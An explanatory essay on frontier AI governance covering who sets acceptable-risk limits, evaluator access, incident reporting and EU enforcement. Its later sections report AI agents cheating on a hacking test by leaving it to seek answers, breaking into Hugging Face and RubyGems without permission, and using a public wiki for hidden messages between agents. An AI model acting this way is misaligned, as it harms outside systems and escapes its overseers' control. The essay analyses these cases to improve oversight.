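A risk assessment can estimate how often a model will help criminals and how much damage they will do, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Most rules for the most capable models let the developer decide. China is the main exception, though its numerical pass marks for chatbots are mostly about content.

### Limits that developers set

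Under the EU Code of Practice, a company sorts each of the four compulsory risks into tiers and decides which tiers it will accept, and with what safeguards. For other risks, the Code lets the company use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The company has to justify how its criteria keep each risk acceptable, as well as all the risks combined, since a model could be just under the limit on all four at once.

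The company must also leave a safety margin, because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. The margin has to be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't give a size.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary coding model, decides to accept at most two additional successful attacks on hospitals a year. In the earlier example, Heron's safeguards cut the additional attacks from 11 to about 1.1, which is within the limit. Heron fails if the company requires its estimate to be no more than half the limit, or one attack, but passes if the company allows three quarters of the limit, or 1.5 attacks. The company chooses both the limit and the margin, so it can adjust either one to get the result it wants.

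CSET stresses that companies must set their criteria in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This helps, but the Code also lets companies update their frameworks. A company that raised its limit from two attacks to three would have to record the change and its reasons. It would also have to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, but the public might not know about the change.

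Other measures ask for less:

| Measure | Who sets the limit | What the limit looks like | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Measurable capability tiers with a safety margin | The AI Office in full; the public sees a summary if necessary |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Capability thresholds for catastrophic risk | The public, apart from redactions |
| NIST's draft on misuse | The developer | Whatever the developer considers suitable | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to publish it |
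| Seoul Commitments | The developer | Thresholds for intolerable risk | The public |

SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage define how large a catastrophe must be. The act doesn't specify how likely such an event may be before a company has to stop. In NIST's draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lets organisations meet its objectives in a manner they "deem appropriate and proportionate".

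### Why expected harm is not enough

One way to set a limit would be to cap the expected harm, but two very different risks can have the same expected harm. Suppose one model causes one death every year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths:

- first model: 1 × 1 death = 1 expected death a year
- second model: 1/10,000 × 10,000 deaths = 1 expected death a year

Over a century, the first model kills 100 people, while the second has about a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing at least 10,000.

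Investigators can study each death that the first model causes and look for a remedy. The second model may cause a disaster without warning. After ten years without one, nobody could tell whether the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, because even at 1 in 100 there is a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster. If the risk were 1 in 100, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. A single disaster could also overwhelm hospitals and emergency services, which small accidents spread over time would not.

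Some safety rules therefore set disproportionately strict limits on large accidents. Under Dutch guidance for hazardous industrial sites, an accident that kills ten or more people should happen at most once in 100,000 years. An accident that kills 100 or more should be 100 times rarer, happening at most once in 10 million years.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in older industries often set the limit on acceptable risk themselves. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, use aviation as their model. A safety-critical function, such as flight control, may fail with a probability of no more than 10^-9 per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying a total of 3 million hours a year would have such a failure about once in 330 years.

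Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains where the number comes from. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gives a target of 10^-7 for all such failures together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally:

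10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour for each failure

The assumption of 100 failures was arbitrary, but the accident rate came from experience.

Nuclear regulators have compared the risk of a reactor accident with the other dangers people face. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, the possibility of a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. The goals guide the regulator's decisions, and plant operators can't choose looser ones.

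AI regulators can't copy the aviation calculation because they have no comparable accident record. Aircraft makers also know how often many of their components fail, while the developer of Heron has to guess how many criminals will try to use it.

A public limit also depends on who checks it. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the main aviation standard, but their source dates from 2011. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The software involved worked as Boeing had specified, but Boeing had underestimated the danger if a faulty sensor triggered it. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

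### What developers' frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The score for each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%. One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three groups, then two others reviewed all the scores.

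| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
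| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

Companies scored especially poorly on defining how much risk they would accept, with Meta highest at 22%. Meta described outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company combined severity and probability in its limit, and none explained how it had chosen the limit or sought the public's view.

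Many thresholds were also vague. Companies wrote that they would act if a model gave "meaningful uplift" but did not define "meaningful". No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

Stelling and colleagues also found clauses that make a company's risk limit depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without adequate protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI had a comparable clause. Each company's reasoning may be correct, but if several companies apply it in turn, the least careful one can lower the standard for everyone.

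These scores measure documents, so a company with careful staff but a vague framework scores badly, while one that breaks detailed promises can score well. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the model card its framework had led people to expect. The draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

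The study has other limits. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The criteria come from an ideal framework based on practice in industries with decades of experience, which Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had published earlier with others. The researchers disclose that they work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, too late for the study to assess the new one.

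A high score for a framework also doesn't show that a company's models behave well. Emmerson and colleagues tested models from five of these companies for their index of systemic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI again came first and second, but xAI scored 60 out of 100, Google 51 and Meta 34, the reverse of their order in the framework study. The two studies measured different things at different times, so neither ranking disproves the other.

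### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl's proposal would take the choice of limit away from the developer. A public authority would first fix the highest failure rate it accepts and the conditions in which the system must work. The developer would then use a statistical test to show that the system meets that standard. They illustrate this with a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians:

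1. The tester collects photographs in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. Software makes many altered copies of each photograph, adding effects such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise.
3. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer. From the spread of these figures, the tester estimates how often a wrong answer would win.
4. The tester averages the estimates for all the photographs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

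The tester doesn't need to see inside the model. Another tester could also repeat the process, which would make a certificate harder to dispute than a developer's statement that the risk is acceptable.

For their car, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of 10^-9. They note that the tester can calculate the necessary number of photographs in advance, but they don't give the result. The statistical bound they use, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that even if the estimated failure rate is zero, the tester needs

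*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*δ*²)

photographs, where *δ* is the acceptable failure rate and *α* is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With *δ* at 10^-9 and *α* at 1%, *n* is about 2.3 × 10^18. At a billion photographs a second, the test would take 73 years. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 2.3 million photographs, which is feasible.

The estimates also have errors. In one experiment with a language model and random typing mistakes, the method estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is close enough for many purposes, but the gap is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

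The method is a poor fit for the catastrophes in the EU Code. It measures only random disturbances, while a criminal would deliberately search for the one wording that defeats Heron's safeguards. The results for language models often don't follow the statistical pattern that the guarantee requires. Random sampling can also miss a rare but disastrous weakness. Levy and Perl acknowledge all these limits and list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

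Testers cannot estimate the risk of a catastrophe directly from how often one occurs. Showing with 99% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 46,000 years without a catastrophe.

Statistical tests could still help with part of the problem. Suppose a regulator required Heron's safeguards to stop at least 99% of attempts to get help with an attack. If testers made 460 independent attempts and all of them failed, they could be 99% confident that the safeguards met the standard for attempts of that kind. Real attackers would invent new kinds, so the regulator would have to keep updating and repeating the test. But the 99% requirement would be more precise than any standard the 12 companies had published.

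### When the EU requires outside evaluators

The EU Code lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable but normally requires outside evaluators to help measure it. Evaluators must have relevant expertise, good information security and, if they need to see confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. It isn't clear how large a fee an evaluator can accept before becoming financially dependent.

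The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. For Heron, this could include access to the model's written reasoning. The developer may not store or analyse the tests without the evaluators' permission, and this restriction makes it harder to train the model to pass the tests.

The Code has two exceptions:

- The new model is at least as safe as a reference model. This can be a model that has been through the full assessment, but it can also be one that reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.
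- The company looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. It must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

The first exception leaves evaluators more time for models that could add new dangers. The second is more worrying because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks, and several developers may need those organisations in the same month. A search and a typical evaluation take 20 business days each, so Heron's developer would need at least eight weeks before release, plus time to agree a contract. If it found no evaluator, it could release Heron after giving the AI Office its justification.

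*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, found wide support for checks of this kind. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These are opinions about a measure that few companies had tried, and they don't show that there are enough qualified auditors.

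The Code also protects evaluators who study a model after its release. The company can't retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code is less specific about evaluators who test before release. The company includes their available reports in its Model Report, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication.

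None of these checks is an audit of a company's whole risk process. The Code calls for outside assurance of that process only "as appropriate", whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require regular audits.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

In 2026 some developers gave outsiders much more access than before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering.

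METR states in the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements are useful because readers can't see what a company has removed, but the evaluator can tell them whether it mattered.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

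OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR employees | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
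| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Power over reports | Narrow redactions, but no veto | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

Anthropic's decision to give up a veto is progress, since all 12 companies in the framework study had scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings. Assessors who can read internal documents and talk to staff may also notice problems that a four-week test of a finished model would miss.

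But a bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't choose a different one or refuse to show its records, whereas METR depends on an agreement with the company it assesses. Redactions can also be extensive, as in the Anthropic case that Liam Byrne raised with the British prime minister. It would help if an independent person, perhaps an official with access to the full text, could settle disputes over what counts as confidential.

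METR also works at both companies. It can compare them, which is valuable, but if it overlooks a danger at one, it may overlook the same danger at the other.

### Whether the public should set the limit

The main argument for letting developers set limits is that, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out, a model's first developer has the most insight into its design and basic capabilities. The Institute also calls methods for managing misuse "still nascent". If legislators had fixed a numerical limit in 2024, they might have chosen a test that soon stopped being informative. Companies that set their own limits can try different approaches and copy the ones that work.

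Developers' knowledge is a good reason to let them estimate the risk, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much of it other people should bear. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, where engineers can estimate how many people will die at each speed, but society has to decide how many deaths to accept in return for faster travel.

The developer also has a conflict of interest. In the earlier example, a trick that defeats some of Heron's safeguards raises the expected damage to hospitals from €5.5 million to €27.5 million a year. Suppose the company could fix the flaw by delaying the release, which would cost it €10 million. The delay would save the hospitals €22 million a year, but the company makes more money by calling the higher risk acceptable, unless it has to pay for the damage. Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival may release a similar model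 during the delay.

A public limit wouldn't remove this conflict. If the law allowed at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, Heron's developer could appear to meet it by assuming that fewer criminals would try to cause one. The capability thresholds that GovAI's researchers proposed are easier to test, but someone still has to decide where to set them.

It would make sense for a legislature or regulator to set the acceptable likelihood and severity of a disaster, much as aviation authorities do. Experts from the regulator and the companies could translate these limits into capability thresholds and required safeguards, and revise them as the evidence improved. Independent evaluators could then test whether a model had crossed a threshold. The first limits would be rough, but people could see and debate them.

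A regulator would need enough expertise to challenge a company's estimates. When the Code came out, the experts who led work on its safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people. They also wanted the Commission to change its recruitment rules and pay, because Britain's AI Security Institute had been hiring from the leading laboratories while the Commission struggled to compete. Until regulators can set good limits themselves, they could at least require every large developer to adopt the best practices its competitors already follow.

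## Incident reporting and enforcement

An assessment before release can miss a danger, so the EU, California and New York also require developers to report serious incidents. The table compares the AI Act and the Code's safety chapter with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
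|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | The same four categories as in California |
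| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
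| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation; accounts differ on later ones |

The New York categories and deadlines come from the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations when the governor signed the act in December 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. The lower figure is somewhat more likely to be current because that article covers the later amendments.

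### What a report involves

The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), does not mention cyberattacks. The Code does, and it sets four deadlines for the first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters
- 10 days for a death
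- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Suppose a gang uses Heron, the imaginary coding model, to lock a hospital's records on 1 October 2027, and the developer discovers the gang's account on 20 October. The developer has until 25 October to tell the AI Office what happened, whom it harmed and how it is responding. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that explains the causes, including how the gang got around the safeguards.

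The reporting deadline starts only once the developer connects the account to the hospital. The Code therefore requires companies to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for customers and others to report them.

In California, the developer probably wouldn't have to report this attack, even if a patient died, because the gang was directing the model and one death is far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe. The required report is also much shorter, covering the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

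SB 53 compensates a little for this by letting members of the public report incidents too, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer. The act requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large ones.

The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but the law firm Freshfields points out that it covers only high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Providers of general-purpose models have to rely on the Act's general wording and the Code.

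### From a question to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Suppose it reads the report on Heron and doubts the developer's claim that its safeguards still stop nine in ten of the additional attacks.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can start by demanding the documentation that the Act already requires and any other information it needs to check a company's compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The company can let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible if their answers are wrong.

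If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test Heron itself or have independent experts do it. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The article mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also lets officials ask for the model's parameters, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can make the company switch off logging that would show how they are testing the model, which matters because a company that saw the tests could prepare its model for them.

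The last step is a request for action. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

1. The provider must comply with its basic duties, such as documentation and the appointment of an EU representative.
2. It must reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and well-supported concern.
3. It must restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

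The article calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can request a better safeguard, but not before it can request a recall. A recall without strong evidence would still be hard to defend in court, since the article allows only measures that are "necessary and appropriate".

Before each step, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If Heron's developer offered to let only vetted security firms use the model's strongest hacking abilities, the Commission could make that promise binding and end the matter.

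All this could take months, but in urgent cases the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. A company might challenge such an order because the Commission added interim measures through secondary legislation, and Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention them.

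### Fines, including for false answers

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €2 billion in turnover could pay up to €60 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

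The same maximum fine applies to a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, ignores a request or refuses access to its model. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for these offences. Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures appear in Article 99, which covers false answers to national authorities.

It makes sense to punish a false answer as severely as a broken duty. If Heron's developer had skipped an evaluation and the fine for lying about it were much smaller than the fine for skipping it, lying would be cheaper than admitting it. An honest mistake is not punishable unless the company was negligent. The Commission must also take into account any promises the company made under a code of practice.

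Before fining a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the offence to impose the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine matters less if the company expects not to be caught. Suppose the developer with €2 billion in turnover would lose €10 million in sales by reporting an incident. With a maximum fine of €60 million, concealment would pay unless the developer expected at least a 1 in 6 chance of being caught and fined the full amount. In California, concealment would pay even if discovery were certain. The penalties would total at most $3 million if the state counted a missing report, a false statement and a broken framework as three violations. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation could cost far more,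 but only if somebody found out.

### The first weeks of enforcement

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, an article on the German site KIberblick, gives a chronology of the weeks after the powers took effect. The main events were these:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
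| Late August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about the wiki |
| 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and is testing both |
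| 11 September | Researchers reveal that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May; the Commission warns that it can recall models |

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

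According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 recipients at the end of August. Most were companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. One set of questions dealt with safety and security, and another with copyright and transparency. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't disclose whether either had received a formal request.

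*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three ways the AI Office can also learn of problems from outsiders. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected violation that falls under the AI Office's exclusive authority. Companies that build products on a model can complain if the model's provider hasn't met its duties. People who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter had recommended such a tool in 2025.

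On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Act was no longer just "a set of rules on paper", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

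### Would the required assessments have found the danger?

The three OpenAI cases are a useful test of the rules because they happened at a company that already had a safety framework and had signed the Code.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was already doing roughly what the Code requires by measuring the full extent of its models' hacking ability, and the harm came from that test. Even a perfect measurement of this ability might not have shown that the models would leave the test to look for the answers, or that the software meant to contain them had a flaw.

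A better assessment could have found the first problem, since testers can check whether a model cheats when it has the chance, and the Code's definitions cover a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. No assessment could have listed the second problem, because nobody knew about the flaw. But a cautious developer could have assumed that some such flaw existed and added another barrier, such as running the test on machines with no internet connection. The Code requires a safety margin when a company judges a model's risk, and a safety margin is just as useful for a test environment.

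The Code's security rules are less helpful here because they deal at length with people or models that try to steal a model's parameters. In this case, the danger to outsiders was that the models would attack another company's systems, which they could do without copying their parameters anywhere. The duty to assess loss of control fits the case better, though the developer still has to work out how such an incident might happen.

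The wiki would have been harder to anticipate. An evaluation of one copy of a model in an isolated environment can't show how a group of agents with internet access will communicate. Testers would have to run many copies together for a long time and look for messages in unexpected places. The Code lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk, but a typical evaluation of about 20 business days might well be too short to reveal it.

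The RubyGems attack is the strongest argument for incident reports. It took place in May, about two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and both cases involved services that supply software packages. If OpenAI understood in May what its agents had done, it had better evidence than any forecast that its models would attack outside systems. The Code requires companies to use what they learn from serious incidents in later assessments. A prompt investigation might have led OpenAI to secure its tests before July.

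### Did regulators learn of it in time?

The public record suggests that companies often didn't report incidents to the AI Office. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Incident reports are confidential, so Benifei might not have known about one. But if he is right, OpenAI didn't warn the AI Office before the incident became public.

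Under the Code, companies must report a serious cyberattack within five days, and this commitment covers a model's whole life, including development. If OpenAI was following the Code, it therefore had a duty to report the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office couldn't yet impose fines in July, and it is doubtful that it could now punish a late report from before August. If OpenAI still hadn't reported the attack on 2 August, the Commission could argue that the violation was continuing.

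The Commission had a report on the wiki by 7 September, but Regnier wouldn't say when it had arrived. The date matters because a report in mid-August would have been much more useful than one on 6 September. Cornelißen cites The Next Web's account that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the matter. Regnier said only that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

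Outside researchers made the RubyGems attack public nearly four months after it happened. If OpenAI hadn't told the AI Office about it by then, the Code's five-day deadline had no effect, either because OpenAI didn't recognise the attack or because it did and didn't report it.

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was below SB 53's reporting threshold. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it would probably have made no difference because New York uses the same categories of reportable incidents.

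### Incidents before a model reaches the market

The American laws clearly cover incidents with models that a company uses only internally. Their weakness is that most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in during a test rarely injures anyone, even when it shows that the developer has lost control of its model.

In the EU the position is nearly the opposite. The Code covers cyberattacks even when they cause no casualties, and it applies throughout a model's life. But a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that the Act doesn't cover incidents with unreleased models, and that a break-in without serious damage doesn't meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The first argument might fail if the model was already important to a service the company sold.

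All of these rules cover near misses only to a limited extent. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company has to include patterns of near misses when it reports a related serious incident, and may have to update its Model Report, but it doesn't have to send a separate incident report for each near miss.

A simple improvement would be to make companies report any case in which a model gains access to an outside system without permission, whatever the damage. This would cover the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk within a few days. It might not cover the wiki incident if anyone was allowed to edit the wiki, so a second category for hidden communication between agents would help. The disadvantage is that there would be many more reports to read.

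### Capacity at the AI Office

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Pour Demain's is a future target and covers all supervision of these models, not just one unit. But the experts who led the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole, so the office is probably short of staff.

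Those experts assumed when drafting the chapter that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. With 10 companies, 36 people would be 3.6 per company, if none of them had other work. They would have to read each company's framework, Model Reports and incident reports, and run their own tests. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. If that happened, the Commission would have to raise the threshold, exempt many models or spend very little time on each.

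In their statement, the experts also complained that AI Office staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so it was nobody's job to follow frontier AI development. They proposed a separate foresight unit to do this. Benifei's complaint a year later about the blog post makes that proposal look sensible.

The office's workload may grow. In May 2026 Christoph noted that the Digital Omnibus, then still under negotiation, would give the office sole authority over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over AI in the largest online platforms.

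In September, Regnier responded for the Commission to doubts about enforcement, saying that the Act was fully in force and that the Commission had the power to act. That is legally correct, but it doesn't show whether the AI Office has enough staff to use that power. The Commission can get help, though. ENISA is testing models, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support evaluations, and Article 92 lets the Commission hire independent experts.

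Independent experts may be hard to find. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research know these models well, but both have agreements with OpenAI, and METR also works inside Anthropic. The implementing regulation doesn't automatically rule them out, but it makes them harder to appoint. If the Commission were too strict about such ties, it might be left with evaluators who had never worked with the models they were supposed to test.

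### The case for cooperation

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice for checking compliance and clarifying questions, and uses its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns. Mätzler, who dealt with the office on behalf of providers before August, found its approach "very cooperative".

One good reason for this is that engineers may explain a problem more frankly in a meeting than lawyers would in a formal reply. The Code encourages frankness by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Another is that a small office can get a safeguard improved in weeks through a binding promise, whereas a fine could lead to years of litigation. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

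The Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is moderately encouraging. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously. But the team enforcing that law was larger and had years of experience from competition cases.

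The AI Office may come to rely on dialogue instead of evidence. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation. Misleading answers in informal meetings may also carry no penalty, because Article 101 ties the fine for misleading information to formal requests under Article 91. If the office sends formal requests mainly to companies it doesn't know well, the developers of the most capable models may answer informally, without risking that fine.

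The office could avoid this with fairly little effort by continuing the meetings and also sending every developer with a systemic-risk model a short formal request, perhaps twice a year. It could ask whether any model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system, including during internal tests, and when the company first knew. Even a small team could read the answers, and a company that left out an attack like the one on RubyGems would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.
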